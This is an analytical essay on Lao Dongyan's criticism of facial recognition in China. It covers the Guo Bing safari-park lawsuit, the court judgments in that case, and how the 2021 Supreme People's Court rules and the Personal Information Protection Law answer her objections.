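# Lao Dongyan on China's Facial Recognition Law: the Guo Bing Case, the 2021 Court Rules and the Personal Information Protection Law

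## Lao Dongyan's first objections and the Guo Bing lawsuit, 2019–2021

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into data and compares it with stored data to verify or find a person's identity. It reached the Chinese market in 2018, according to TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology. By late 2020, shops took payment by face scan, hotels used face scans to check guests' identities, and some buildings admitted people only by face scan. The state also promoted the technology. *FRT Regulation in China* (Lee and Zhou, 2025) reports that the government values it for social control and public security, and that state-owned firms in banking, telecommunications and transport record citizens' faces. At the time, China had no statute specifically on face data.

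Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, became one of the best-known critics of this spread. The University of Toronto's profile *Dongyan Lao* lists her two main subjects as criminal law in a "risk society" and functionalism, an approach in which judges interpret statutes according to their purpose. From October 2019 she took up the issue of facial data, first in essays for a general audience, then in a dispute with the managers of her housing compound, and later in a law review article on China's first lawsuit over facial recognition.

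### The subway plan

On 29 October 2019, Zhan Minghui, director of the Beijing Rail Traffic Control Center, announced that the city's subway would scan faces at its security checks. *Facial recognition tech to be applied at subways* (Xin, 2019) reported that the official reason was transport efficiency and that the method was to divide passengers into groups. Hong Kong Free Press (2019), citing state media, added that the planners wanted a "passenger credit system" and that people on a "white list" would clear security faster.

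Lao replied on 31 October with a post on her public WeChat account. Reading the China Dream, a site that translates Chinese intellectuals, describes the post as a statement of personal and professional opinion, not a scholarly article. Asia Times' *China's academics tackle the Big Brother state* (2019) quotes her first reaction to the news, in Jeffrey Ding's translation, as "This is crazy." She wrote that people already showed identity cards to enter a campus or collect their mail, and scanned their faces to check in at a hotel. Subway security had gone from checking bags to checking bodies and now faces, and she saw nothing to stop the trend from extending to genes.

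Lao's central claim was that in China, any personal data a company controls is in effect under the government's control as well. Because particular people run the government, she argued, a handful of individuals control everyone's data. China Digital Times' *Lao Dongyan* translates the passage in which she says these people "are obviously not gods" and have selfish desires and weaknesses like anybody else. Misuse by public authorities frightened her most. Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor's social media denunciation of facial recognition* (2019) reproduces a passage in which she wrote that people could not know in advance what they might lose through such misuse, whether property, reputation, occupation or freedom.

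According to The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing*, she also complained that the authorities had not consulted the public or explained how the screening would sort people, which left room for discrimination, and that there was little evidence it would speed up the subway. She asked the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of the national legislature, to review whether the measure was legitimate at all and to consider legislation against the arbitrary use of facial recognition. Her request rested on the principle that individuals should have a right to oppose any organisation's arbitrary access to their biometric information. This is data drawn from the body, such as a face, fingerprint or iris, that identifies a person and cannot be changed after a leak.

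### Collection, storage and use

Lao also made a broader case against facial recognition. Adrian (2026) reposted an English version, *Five Common Misconceptions About Facial Recognition*, on a vendor's website, but the argument dates from about the time of the WeChat post. In it Lao mentions a face-swapping app "released this year", which fits ZAO, an app that had just gone viral when Lu (2019) wrote *Facial recognition app a double-edged sword* that September. She also describes face scans at subway security as only beginning to appear.

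Lao thought most people mistook facial recognition for a quick identity check. An operator who connects it to a dense network of cameras can trace a person's daily movements, match people to vehicles, infer who is related to whom and identify frequent contacts. Whether an operator does any of this depends on their intentions.

Facial recognition works at a distance and without contact, so it can collect people's data without their noticing. Lao cited an expert estimate, from the magazine *China Newsweek*, that cameras capture a person in China more than 500 times a day. The estimate counts all camera captures, not just face scans. Lao acknowledged this limit when she told another magazine that "we have no way of knowing" how many of those cameras recognise faces, as The World of Chinese reported. Part of her complaint is that people can't agree to a scan they don't know about. Even when people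 appear to agree, she argued, the collector has usually told them too little about who is collecting the data, for what purpose and at what risk. Their agreement is then not informed consent, which a person must give freely and with that knowledge.

Lao cited three incidents to support her concerns about storage. One company had left a database with 2.56 million user records open without a password. Reporters had found a seller offering 170,000 facial records. At a security competition, a young graduate of Zhejiang University got past a face-controlled entry system in two and a half minutes and replaced the faces stored on the device. These cases show that leaks and break-ins happen but not how often, and Lao conceded that nobody knew where the leaked data would end up. Her argument depends more on the fact that people can't replace a leaked face the way they can a leaked password. Yet there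 was no mandatory standard for how collectors should protect the data.

Lao expected the worst problems to arise when facial data was used. Operators had already extended facial recognition from security and payment to pension collection, tax verification, tourist attractions and monitoring pupils in class. She blamed an alliance between the state, which had found a convenient security tool, and businesses that wanted growth.

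Lao then answered three arguments that she evidently heard often. The first was that people already accept fingerprinting. She replied that statutes authorise the authorities to take fingerprints for identity documents, while face collection generally has no such basis, and that a fingerprint reveals little about where its owner goes. She added that people know when they are being fingerprinted, and asked how many would put up with it hundreds of times a day. To those who cited airports, she said that airports had managed security for years without facial recognition, and that a passenger who accepts a scan there has not agreed to one everywhere else.

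The third reply was to make facial recognition lanes in the subway voluntary, and her answer to it is less convincing. She argued that properly informed passengers would mostly refuse, and that crowded stations could not manage two kinds of lane. A survey of more than 6,000 people by the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, reported by Asia Times, gives the prediction some support, with 74% preferring traditional identity cards. But if most people would refuse, that is a reason to inform them and let them refuse. Only her point about crowded stations counts against offering the choice.

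She did not want a total ban. Public authorities, in her view, should not collect ordinary citizens' face data without clear legal authorisation. Businesses could use the technology on four conditions, which Adrian's repost gives in full:

1. The collector explains the relevant facts and risks clearly and obtains consent beforehand. Without explicit consent it passes nothing to third parties, government agencies included. Exceptions for criminal investigation and national security stay narrow and follow strict procedures.
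2. The collector works openly and takes only the data that the stated purpose needs.
3. The collector keeps the data safe and answers in law if it fails to. When a person withdraws consent or asks for deletion, it deletes the data.
4. The setting is lawful and the method proportionate. Data from one setting stays there, unless the person could reasonably have foreseen the further use.

Consent comes first on the list, but Lao wrote that protection based on consent was already becoming less and less adequate as the technology advanced. The other three conditions bind the collector regardless of what a person has signed.

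### The gate at her own compound

In March 2020 Lao found posters in the lifts of her Beijing housing compound with a request for every resident to download an app and submit face data for a new entry system. The Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported this that December, and TechNode summarised the report in English.

She first posted her research on the risks in a residents' chat group of more than 200 people, then in a second group of nearly 500, where other residents joined in. Until then, the residents had mainly objected to the managers asking for details of their property certificates. On 15 March she wrote a detailed legal opinion arguing that the scheme broke existing law, and sent it to the property management company and the neighbourhood committee. The South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition data leaks are rampant in China* also reports the letters, and notes that Lao had knowledge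 and resources that most people lack.

A few days later the director of the neighbourhood office, the lowest tier of city administration, invited Lao to a meeting with both recipients. They seemed to her mostly worried about their legal risk. She told them that notifying residents is not the same as obtaining their consent, and that criminal law treats acquiring personal data without consent as illegal. When they asked how they could avoid the risk, she asked who would keep the data and how.

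The officials suggested that the property company could store the facial data on its own local network, or give it to either the convenience service centre, a local government office, or the police. Many residents had already submitted their facial data by then, and nobody had decided where it should go. Two of the three options would have given public authorities data that a private company had collected for door access. This supports Lao's claim of the previous October with evidence from only one compound, but the officials volunteered it. Leaving the data with the property company also worried her. She said that in the internet age trouble appears where security is weakest, and she could not see what motive a property manager had to protect such data.

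By the end of the meeting, the neighbourhood office had proposed that residents who did not want to submit their faces could enter by using a key card or a mobile phone app, or by registering their identity documents. This was the kind of voluntary choice that Lao had called unworkable in the subway. A compound has far fewer people to let in, which may explain the difference. The concession came from officials anxious about liability and applied only to her compound, and there was no ruling on whether the original demand was lawful.

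### The law before 2021

Lao invoked rules spread across several statutes, of which the Cybersecurity Law was the most specific. Its Article 41 required network operators that collected personal information to respect lawfulness, propriety and necessity, meaning they needed a legal basis, a proper purpose, and means no more intrusive than that purpose required. They also had to publish their rules, state the purpose, method and scope of collection, and obtain consent. Article 43 gave people the right to have their data deleted when an operator had broken the law or its agreement with them.

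Since a 2013 amendment, Article 14 of the Consumer Protection Law has also given consumers a right to the protection of their personal information. Article 29, which the law firm Guantao's note *头盔哥来了,开发商咋办* quotes, repeats the principle of lawfulness, propriety and necessity for businesses and requires them to keep the data confidential and secure. Article 253-1 of the Criminal Law makes it an offence to illegally obtain citizens' personal information, or to illegally sell or provide it to others. Lao's warning at the compound meeting was based on this provision.

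The Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021. Its Article 111, which carries over a provision of the earlier General Provisions of Civil Law, protects personal information but does not expressly call it a right. Article 1035 restates the principles of lawfulness, propriety and necessity alongside the requirement of consent, and Article 1037 includes a right to deletion much like the one in the Cybersecurity Law.

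The wording of Article 111 matters because a person can sue for breach of contract or for tort. A breach of contract is a broken agreement, while a tort is a wrongful harm to a right or interest that the law protects whatever the parties agreed. A business that loses a contract claim can write new terms for its next customer. If the court finds a tort, new terms alone may not be enough, because the customer's protection did not come from the terms.

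### Guo Bing and the safari park

Guo Bing went to court three days before Lao published her subway post. In April 2019, Guo, an associate professor of law at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, had paid 1,360 yuan for an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park for himself and his wife. The couple gave their names and identity card numbers, and the park took their photographs, along with fingerprints that they would use to enter.

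The park then switched from fingerprints to faces. In July it texted pass holders about activating facial recognition. In October it shut the fingerprint gates. On 17 October it told members they had to register their faces to get in, according to the Hangzhou Government's *Park alters entry rules following facial recognition tech lawsuit* (2019). Guo declined and asked for his money back. The park told him he would not get a full refund, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Law professor challenges facial recognition technology* (2019). On 28 October he sued in the Fuyang District People's Court in Hangzhou.

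Early in November, after the case had made the news, the park offered visitors a choice between fingerprint and facial recognition. The offer might have ended an ordinary consumer dispute, but Guo told the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* that he was suing "to fight the abuse of facial recognition" and not for compensation.

Guo Bing asked the court to invalidate the park's terms requiring fingerprinting and facial recognition, to order the deletion of his data with a third party as witness, and to award damages. His lawyer, Ma Ce, told CGTN (2021) that they relied on contract law, consumer protection law, the Cybersecurity Law and national standards on personal information. The park based its defence only on the contract.

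### What the courts decided

The Fuyang court ruled on 20 November 2020, according to China Justice Observer's record *Guo Bing v Hangzhou Wildlife World*. The court awarded Guo 1,038 yuan (678 for the lost benefit of his contract and 360 for travel) and ordered the park to delete the facial data, including photographs, that he had submitted for the pass. It rejected his other claims, including the request to declare the park's notices and text messages invalid, as Xinmin Evening News reported in *看动物刷人脸？* (2020).

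Lao's 2022 article *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* gives the most detailed account of the courts' reasoning. It analyzes the judgments in what the press had named the "first facial recognition case". Lao sets out the courts' grounds before criticizing them. The two courts agreed on most points.

Both courts treated the case as a contract dispute between equal parties. They looked first to the General Provisions of Civil Law and the Contract Law, also cited the Consumer Protection Law, and did not apply the Cybersecurity Law. They ruled for the park on the fingerprints. A conspicuous notice at the ticket office had told buyers that the pass required fingerprints, and Guo had voluntarily bought the pass, supplied his prints and used them at the gate several times. The courts held that this was valid consent after reasonable notice. They also held that the park had not taken away his freedom of choice as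 a consumer, because he could have bought single tickets at 220 yuan each.

The parties had agreed on fingerprints, so the courts regarded the park's notices about facial recognition as an attempt to change the contract. Guo had never accepted the change, and the park was in breach for altering the terms on its own. But on the same ground, the courts refused his request for a declaration. They reasoned that if the notices had never become part of his contract, he had no direct legal interest in them and could not ask a judge to strike them down.

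The courts also held that collecting biometric information for the pass met the requirements of lawfulness, propriety and necessity. The Fuyang court said that fingerprints and faces let the park identify pass holders and admit them faster. The appeal court added that an annual pass belongs to a particular person, and that biometric checks are accurate and convenient. Guo had not proved that the park had mishandled his data, and the courts presumed that it had taken reasonable care to keep the data secure.

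Guo did win on the photographs. The first court found that collecting them went beyond what was necessary, because the agreed method of entry was by fingerprint. South China Morning Post's *Chinese court orders wildlife park to delete facial recognition data* quotes the court's announcement of this finding. The park maintained that it had never converted the photographs into facial recognition data. The appeal judges found that it had intended to, which exceeded the purpose of collection and was improper. The text messages urging Guo to activate facial recognition showed a possible danger to his personal interest in his facial features, but neither court found a tort.

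Both sides appealed. On 9 April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the award and the order to delete Guo's facial data, according to *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case* (Ma, 2021). It also ordered the park to delete his fingerprints, which the first court had let it keep. Both courts thus accepted that a person can demand deletion when a processor (the company or body that decides how and why personal information is collected and used) breaks the law or its agreement. Neither court granted Guo's request for a third party to witness the deletion.

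The judgment gave people less power to refuse face scans than state media suggested when they announced that people could now "bravely say no to facial recognition". South China Morning Post's *China’s first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end* pointed out that the court had not examined whether the park could go on turning away customers who withheld their faces. Guo won because the park had changed the terms after he bought his pass, an argument unavailable to a new customer whose terms already required a face scan. Sixth Tone reported that Guo had hoped for a precedent that would deter other venues. He applied to the Zhejiang High People's Court for a retrial, which it refused later in 2021. The following year, Lao wrote that the landmark case had failed to produce a landmark judgment.

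## Lao's six criticisms of the Guo Bing judgments

In her article, Lao approves of the judgments' recognition of a right to deletion, which she calls a bright spot in the case law on personal information, but almost everything else she says about them is critical. Her main criticism is that the judges treated a test case as a dispute over the terms of a zoo pass.

### A test case treated as a contract dispute

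Xinmin Evening News reported that Guo sued for invasion of privacy as well as breach of contract. He relied on the Consumer Protection Law and the Cybersecurity Law, which place duties on businesses regardless of what their customers have agreed to, but the courts started from general contract rules.

Lao objects that these contract rules are designed for equal parties, whereas the park wrote the terms, ran the gates and held the data. In such a relationship, she argues, the rules favour the stronger side, and here they left the park free to go on introducing face scans for other pass holders. They also let the judges avoid the question that had made the case famous, which was who should bear the risks of facial recognition and who should get the benefits. Xinmin Evening News similarly commented, days after the first judgment, that the court had solved one man's problem without ruling on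 whether face scans were lawful.

Lao calls this a "hard case", meaning that the difficulty lay in the law, not in the facts or evidence. Existing law had no ready answer, so the judges would have had to develop one. She thinks Chinese courts habitually sidestep such cases and so lose the chance to adapt old statutes to new conditions. She cites intellectual property as a precedent, because courts there have used general principles to protect domain names, unregistered trademarks and unoriginal databases without a clear statutory basis. The precedent is awkward because she takes these examples from an article by Cui Guobin that is presented in its title as a critique of judicial lawmaking.

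She also describes how a court should decide a case like Guo's. Judges should weigh the interests of the public and of the legal system as well as those of the two parties, and should not freely trade off an important personal right. They should work out where the law is heading and try to rule in line with it. Before settling on a result, they should imagine how everyone affected would behave in response, and reconsider if they don't like what they foresee.

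There is a decent case for the judges' restraint, and Lao concedes part of it. The judges were under great public pressure, and she finds their caution understandable within the existing judicial system. She credits the first court with putting the case before its adjudication committee, an internal body that reviews difficult cases, and with holding an expert meeting on the right to deletion. She also accepts that a court may stay conservative while the direction of the law is unclear. But she thinks it was clear in this case, because the legislature had published a draft of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), a general statute on personal data, a month before the first judgment.

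But the draft was not law, and it appeared in October 2020, so the park could not have followed it in 2019. A court that hears two parties is also badly placed to measure risks to a whole society. Mei Xiaying's *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* (2022) reports a related worry among some scholars that judges would end up doing administrators' work if people could bring general personality-rights claims over their data.

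Some of Lao's criticisms rely on duties already in the Cybersecurity Law, which the judges needed only to apply. Their restraint is easier to defend where she wants them to supervise deletion or set a stricter standard for biometric data, because both would be new.

### Face data as a right or an interest

The courts found a breach of contract but no tort. Lao's first criticism is that they treated Guo's biometric data as a mere interest rather than a right. A right has a defined holder and binds everyone, including people who have no contract with the holder. An interest is weaker because its protection depends more on whether a court thinks the particular harm deserves a remedy.

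Lao argues that three statutes, read together, make personal information a right, and that the case is even stronger for face data because it is more sensitive. The Consumer Protection Law explicitly uses the word "right". The Criminal Law lists the offence of infringing citizens' personal information among crimes against personal and democratic rights. Article 111 of the Civil Code does not use the word, but the Code regulates personal information in the same chapter as the right to privacy. She also argues that, by the logic of the appeal court's own findings about the photographs, the judges should have found a tort as well.

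The consumer statute supports Lao well. The Civil Code supports her less, since it took effect after the first judgment and its drafters could easily have written "right" if they had meant it. Mei reports that the prevailing view among scholars is that the drafters deliberately created only a protected interest. Lao also writes as if the park had already extracted face data from the photographs, but the park denied this, and in the passage she quotes from the appeal judgment, the court found only an intention and a danger. Guantao argued after the first judgment that a photograph of a face does not automatically count as biometric information. If so, the park's wrong was taking photographs for a purpose Guo had not agreed to, which may still be a tort, but a narrower one than Lao describes.

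Some scholars doubt that individual rights are the best tool. Ding Xiaodong's *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* (2018) argues that an exclusive right over personal information would make ordinary gossip unlawful, since people gossip without the subject's consent. Individual control also protects people poorly. Ding cites a survey in which only 4.5% of respondents always read privacy notices, and an estimate that an American would need 244 hours a year to read the notices of every website they visit. He would give people extra protection as consumers and have the state regulate the risks.

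Gao Fuping's *个人信息保护* (2018) starts from the social function of personal information, which people need to recognise and judge those they deal with. He therefore thinks society should decide, through custom and law, how the information may be used. He would generally permit its use, require consent only for sensitive data, and focus the law on misuse after collection. Mei adds that misuse of data usually raises the risk of harm without causing a loss that a court can measure. Damages therefore work badly, and he prefers public enforcement with heavy fines.

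None of this is a defence of the judgments. Ding and Gao wrote before Guo sued, and Ding agrees with Lao that private law wrongly assumes the parties are equal. Mei counts facial data among the riskier kinds and thinks even the PIPL restricts facial recognition too little.

Zhu Zhen's *捍卫权利模式* (2022) defends the rights model and answers Gao. Zhu points out that the free flow of information and the economic value of data are public interests, but so is living in a society that protects everyone's privacy, and this competing interest supports a right. Zhu also argues that a right does not have to mean exclusive control. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Zhu holds that a right allows its holder to make a demand, while people whom the law protects only through other people's duties have to wait for an official to act. Judges can also derive new duties from a right as technology changes.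 Zhu accepts that a data protection statute would still consist mostly of duties on those who handle data.

Zhu's modest version of the right fits Lao's position better than the exclusive right that Ding and Gao attack, because Lao herself has little faith in consent and three of her six criticisms concern the processor's duties. Such a right would matter most to the new customers whom the contract ruling left unprotected.

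### Consent and the price of a ticket

Lao's second criticism is that the courts mistook Guo's cooperation in giving his fingerprints for informed consent. Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law already required disclosure, and a 2017 national standard listed what collectors should tell people beforehand, including where and for how long they will store the data, how well they can protect it and whether they will share it. For sensitive data, the standard called for voluntary, specific and fully informed consent. The park's notices fell well short of this and did not warn of risks.

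Lao acknowledges that the standard was only a recommendation, but she reads it as spelling out what Article 41 requires. A cautious court could have rejected that reading, but it would still have had to explain how a sign telling buyers to provide fingerprints satisfied Article 41 itself. Her point about risk warnings is weaker, because neither Article 41 nor the list she takes from the standard expressly mentions them. She has to infer them from the general idea of being fully informed.

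Lao also disputes the courts' view that single tickets gave Guo a real choice, and compares the prices. A single ticket cost 220 yuan, while Guo paid 1,360 yuan (Lao also gives 1,380) for an annual pass with unlimited visits. For one person, the pass would pay for itself on the seventh visit. Guo's pass covered two people, so he and his wife would have recovered the cost on their fourth visit together. Someone who went once a month and wanted to avoid giving a fingerprint would spend 2,640 yuan a year on single tickets, almost twice the price of the pass.

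Single tickets were therefore a reasonable alternative for occasional visitors but a poor one for pass buyers. Lao rejects the view that the price difference was a discount the park was free to offer in return for biometric data. The park needs to check identity because the pass belongs to a particular person, she says, so in principle it should accept any method that proves who the holder is. To give visitors a real choice, the park would have had to offer the same pass with another way of proving identity. Her argument holds only if the park had a workable alternative to biometrics, and she argues that it did when she discusses necessity.

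### Deletion without verification

Lao's third criticism concerns the right to deletion, the one part of the judgments she praises. By refusing Guo's request to have a third party witness the deletion, the courts left the park to decide how to delete his data and whether to do it properly. Lao compares the result to a cake drawn on paper. She notes that the draft PIPL extended the right beyond what existing statutes granted, for example to people who withdraw consent. If the legislature was strengthening the right, she argues, the courts should have made sure people could use it.

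Lao is right that Guo could not check the deletion himself. He had no access to the park's systems, so he would probably never have known if it had kept a copy. But she goes too far in calling a third-party witness necessary. None of the provisions she cites mentions a witness, and someone who watches an employee delete a file learns nothing about backups or copies that a supplier holds. The court could have ordered the park to list every place where it had stored the data and to certify in writing that it had erased them. Guo could then have held the park to its written statement, and the order would have been a smaller step for a cautious judge.

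### Necessity and efficiency

The courts had approved biometric entry for its accuracy and speed. Lao complains that neither court explained what lawfulness, propriety and necessity mean, and that both relied mostly on Guo's consent. But the Cybersecurity Law and the Civil Code list these principles separately from consent, which would be unnecessary if consent were enough to satisfy them.

She treats each of the three as a separate requirement. Under the national standard's test for necessity, a collector could take a type of data only if the product or service could not function without it. The park had to ensure that only the holder of an annual pass could use it. Staff could do that by checking identity cards, so the park did not need fingerprints or faces. Lao considers the gain in speed slight and far out of proportion to the risk of leaks and misuse. She argues that if a faster queue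 is enough to show necessity, every use of facial recognition will pass the test.

This is her strongest criticism. The park already had the names and identity card numbers of Guo and his wife, so it had what it needed to check them manually. The first court's treatment of the photographs also supports her. The court found them unnecessary for the method of entry in the contract, when it should have asked what the pass itself required. Under the court's approach, a company can make face scans necessary by writing them into its terms.

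Her argument has two weak points. She gives no figures for queues or staff costs, so "slight" is only her judgment. Her test is also very strict. Identity card checks can replace face scanners at almost any door, so the test, taken literally, would rule out most commercial uses of facial recognition for entry, even where scanning is much faster. She also weighs the gain in speed against the risk, which is a more flexible test, and the park's case still looks weak under it.

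### Special risks and the burden of proof

The appeal court said that biometric information needs more careful handling and strict protection, but Lao sees no sign that it applied this standard. Both courts accepted minimal notice as the basis for consent, left deletion to the park, accepted efficiency in place of necessity, and treated any alternative ticket as a real choice. She thinks they overlooked what makes face data different. Besides leaks, she warns of manipulation, discrimination, difficulty getting a remedy, and a society resembling a prison under constant watch, where people become transparent to whoever holds their data.

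Much of this fifth criticism repeats the earlier ones, since a court that had taken consent, deletion and necessity seriously would already have protected Guo's data better. It adds a demand for an openly stated, stricter standard, most of which the judges would have had to create themselves. The danger of a surveillance society comes from many gates and cameras whose operators share data, not from one zoo gate. A judge who compares only one visitor's interests with one park's will never see that danger. Lao concludes that judges should look beyond the parties, but this is at least as good a reason to prefer regulators, as Mei does, because they can look at all the gates together.

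Lao's last criticism is that the courts presumed the park had kept Guo's data safe. Lao argues that the park should have had to show that it had complied with the Cybersecurity Law and the national standard, which made it responsible for security.

Lao moves rather quickly from a duty to do something to a duty to prove it in court, although the first does not automatically bring the second. The practical argument is better, because the park knew what security measures it had taken and Guo had no way of finding out. Ding explains that visitors will rarely do better than Guo because data may pass through several companies before anyone misuses them, and by then the person affected can't trace the harm to its source.

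A claimant can sometimes avoid the problem by suing over the collection itself. Gu Cheng, who had sued a property management company, argued on appeal that he did not need evidence of a leak because he had never alleged one, according to a 2022 judgment of the Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court. The same reasoning would have helped Guo with his claim that the park should not have collected his biometric data at all, but it would not have helped him find out whether the data were safe.

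### What the award encourages

Lao considers how the judgments will influence consumers and companies. Guo received 1,038 yuan, less than he had paid for the pass, more than 17 months after he filed his claim. Lao concludes that a rational person whose data a company has misused will put up with it, because the compensation is far too small to justify the time and money a lawsuit takes. A shrewd company, Lao argues, will carry on without proper consent, because few customers are stubborn enough to sue, and if one of them wins, the company only has to delete that person's data and pay for the actual loss.

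Simple arithmetic supports her. If one pass holder in a thousand sued and won the same sum, the awards would cost the park about one yuan per pass holder. By contrast, Gao notes that Shanghai's market regulator fined a financial information company 500,000 yuan in 2015 for illegally collecting and using consumers' information. That fine was more than 480 times Guo's award, and it did not require a customer willing to spend a year and a half in court.

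But Lao offers a forecast, with no data on what claimants or companies did afterwards, and she considers only the money. The park stopped insisting on face scans soon after Guo sued, long before any court ordered it to pay, so bad publicity seems to have worked faster than the award. Many people also heard that Guo had won. Biometric Update's *Chinese court upholds face biometric data collection complaint verdict* reported the appeal as a ruling in his favour, which might have encouraged people who read nothing else to sue. Publicity is an unreliable deterrent, though, because the first case of its kind attracted national attention, and a company that scans faces without proper consent can expect the next one to attract much less.

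## The 2021 Interpretation and the PIPL measured against Lao's criticisms

New national rules followed within months of the appeal judgment in Guo Bing's case. On 28 July 2021 China's Supreme People's Court published the 2021 Interpretation, formally the *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of Law* (2021). This judicial interpretation instructs lower courts on how to apply existing statutes. On 20 August the legislature passed the PIPL, a statute that both regulators and courts enforce.

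### The court's rules on facial recognition

The 2021 Interpretation has 16 articles and took effect on 1 August 2021. It treats the unlawful use of facial recognition in hotels, shopping malls, banks, stations and other business or public places as an infringement of personality rights and interests, which under the Civil Code include privacy and personal information. China Justice Observer's *SPC Imposes Stricter Limits on Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) lists the other infringements by processors: concealing their rules for handling face data, handling it without legally required consent, departing from the method they announced or agreed to, letting the data leak, passing it on unlawfully, and offending public order.

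A processor that relies on consent must get separate consent, requested specifically and not bundled with its general terms. Forcing someone to agree, openly or in disguise, is an infringement, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues New Rules for Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). A processor is not liable if it acts in a public health emergency, protects someone's life, health or property in another emergency, safeguards public security, or reports news in the public interest. It is also not liable if it stays reasonably within what the person agreed to.

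Several rules make it easier to sue. According to *China's Supreme People's Court sets rules for facial recognition technology*, a commentary by the law firm Garrigues, the processor must prove that it complied with the law or that an exemption applies. Claimants can recover the reasonable costs of investigation, evidence and a lawyer, and can ask for an injunction to prevent harm. Prosecutors and consumer associations can bring public-interest suits.

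A customer can also ask a court to strike out a standard term that gives the processor an indefinite, irrevocable and transferable right to process face data. If a processor breaks its agreement about such data, the customer can demand deletion even when the contract has no deletion clause. If a property manager accepts only face scans, residents can insist on another reasonable way to enter. Lao's neighbours got that choice in 2020 because local officials were worried about liability, but residents can now get it from a court.

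None of this helped Guo, because the 2021 Interpretation does not apply to anything a processor did before 1 August 2021.

### The general statute

The PIPL took effect on 1 November 2021 and covers all personal information. Article 5 requires processing to be lawful, proper, necessary and in good faith. Article 6 requires a processor to have a clear and reasonable purpose, use the method that least affects people's rights, and collect only the information necessary for that purpose.

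Article 13 lists the grounds on which a processor may handle data. Consent is one of them, but a processor does not need consent if it has another ground, such as needing the data to perform a contract with the person, carry out a statutory duty or respond to a public health emergency.

Articles 28 to 30 are stricter about sensitive information, which includes biometric and medical data, financial accounts and a person's movements. The processor must have a specific purpose and "sufficient necessity", and must protect the data strictly. It must also get separate consent and explain why it needs the data and how its use will affect the person.

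### Lao's remarks on the new rules

Lao's 2022 article contains only a few sentences on either the 2021 Interpretation or the PIPL. She writes that the Guo Bing judgments clearly conflict with both instruments on the right to know, the right to deletion and the processor's security duties. She is correct about the right to know and the security duties. Her claim about deletion is harder to defend, because the courts ordered the park to delete Guo's data. Neither instrument adds the outside check she wanted.

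Lao also says that the PIPL widens the grounds for deletion, and that later versions added a ground missing from the first draft, for data the processor no longer needs for its purpose. She infers that Article 5 puts lawfulness, propriety and necessity above consent, because the statute states these principles first and consent appears later among the detailed rules. In her view, consent is therefore only one factor in deciding whether processing is lawful, and cannot show that it is proper or necessary.

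The official explanation of the draft PIPL, however, calls notice and consent the "core" of the processing rules. Cheng Xiao, Lao's colleague at Tsinghua, goes further in *论个人信息处理中的个人同意* (2021), calling them the fundamental standard for judging whether processing is lawful, unless a statute provides otherwise. But Cheng is mainly asking when processing may begin, while Lao is asking whether consent is enough. The PIPL's text supports Lao on the second question. Article 6 applies whatever legal ground the processor relies on, and Article 28 requires sufficient necessity even when the processor has separate consent. Lawmakers also strengthened the wording on necessity in August 2021, days before they passed the law.

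This section compares the two instruments with each of Lao's six criticisms. Lao did not make this point-by-point comparison herself, and the conclusions are not hers.

### Tort and compensation

Lao wanted the courts to treat face data as a right and to find a tort as well as a breach of contract. Claimants can now sue in tort, because the 2021 Interpretation makes unlawful face processing an infringement and Article 69 of the PIPL makes processors liable for the harm they cause.

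Whether people have a full right over their data is still unsettled. The PIPL protects "rights and interests" in personal information, a term that let its drafters avoid choosing between the two. In *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成* (2022), Zhang Xiang, a law professor at Peking University, finds confusion and hesitation on this point in the legislative record. Wang Qinghua's *个人信息权的体系化解释* (2022) argues more confidently that the law creates a bundle of rights, including rights to know, to decide, to obtain copies and to have data deleted. For someone in Guo's position, being able to sue in tort matters more than whether the law calls this protection a right.

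Guo would still have some difficulty applying the 2021 Interpretation to his photographs. It covers face data that a processor handles with facial recognition or has generated with it, and the park denied ever converting the photographs into such data. He would have an easier argument under Article 14 of the PIPL, which requires a processor that relies on consent to ask for it again when it changes its purpose for using the data, whether or not the data are biometric.

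The PIPL also changed the financial incentives. Under Article 69, a court can base damages on the claimant's loss or the processor's gain, or set a reasonable sum if neither can be determined. In serious cases, Article 66 allows regulators to fine a company up to 50 million yuan, about 48,000 times Guo's award, or 5% of its previous year's turnover. In less serious cases, however, they can fine a company only if it refuses to correct the violation. A company that stops when caught may lose only its unlawful gains, so the shrewd company in Lao's forecast still has some reason to take the risk.

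### Consent and the right to refuse

The park's notice telling buyers to provide fingerprints would not be enough today. Article 14 requires voluntary, explicit and fully informed consent. Article 17 requires the processor to identify itself and state its purpose, its method, the kinds of data, how long it will keep them and how people can exercise their rights. Article 30 also requires it to explain the effect on the person, which comes close to the risk warning that Lao had to infer from older law. Unlike the national standard she relied on, however, Article 17 does not require a processor to tell people how well it can protect their data.

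People's freedom to refuse is less secure. Article 16 forbids a processor to deny a product or service to people who withhold consent, unless their data is necessary to provide it. If a court saw the annual pass as the service, the park would have had to sell Guo one without a scan. But a court could also see entry to the park as the service and point him to single tickets again. Lao complained that those tickets were not comparable in price and convenience, and neither instrument expressly requires an alternative that is. The rule on standard terms won't necessarily help either, because it covers perpetual and irrevocable permissions, and a term can require a scan at the gate without including such a permission.

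A processor might also avoid asking for consent by claiming that it needs face scans to perform a contract. Garrigues reads the separate consent rule as applying only when the processor relies on consent. Wang Liming's *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题* (2022) instead describes the rule for sensitive data as requiring both a specific purpose and separate consent, which would leave less room for this argument. Even on Garrigues' reading, the park would have to show sufficient necessity under Article 28.

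The two instruments thus address most of Lao's criticisms about information but only some of those about choice. Her wider doubt about consent also remains. Yang Weiqin of Yunnan University finds many built-in weaknesses in notice and consent in *敏感个人信息告知同意规则的制度逻辑、规范解释与补强* (2024). Yang would keep the rule for sensitive data but use it to prevent and allocate risk, with requirements that vary with the risk.

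### Who checks a deletion

Article 47 requires a processor to delete personal data on its own initiative when it has achieved its purpose, no longer needs the data, stops providing the service or reaches the end of the storage period. It must also delete the data when the person withdraws consent, or when it has broken the law or its agreement. If it fails to act, the person can demand deletion, and if it refuses, the person can sue under Article 50. Guo bought his annual pass in April 2019, so under this rule the park would probably have had to delete his data in 2020, before the first judgment.

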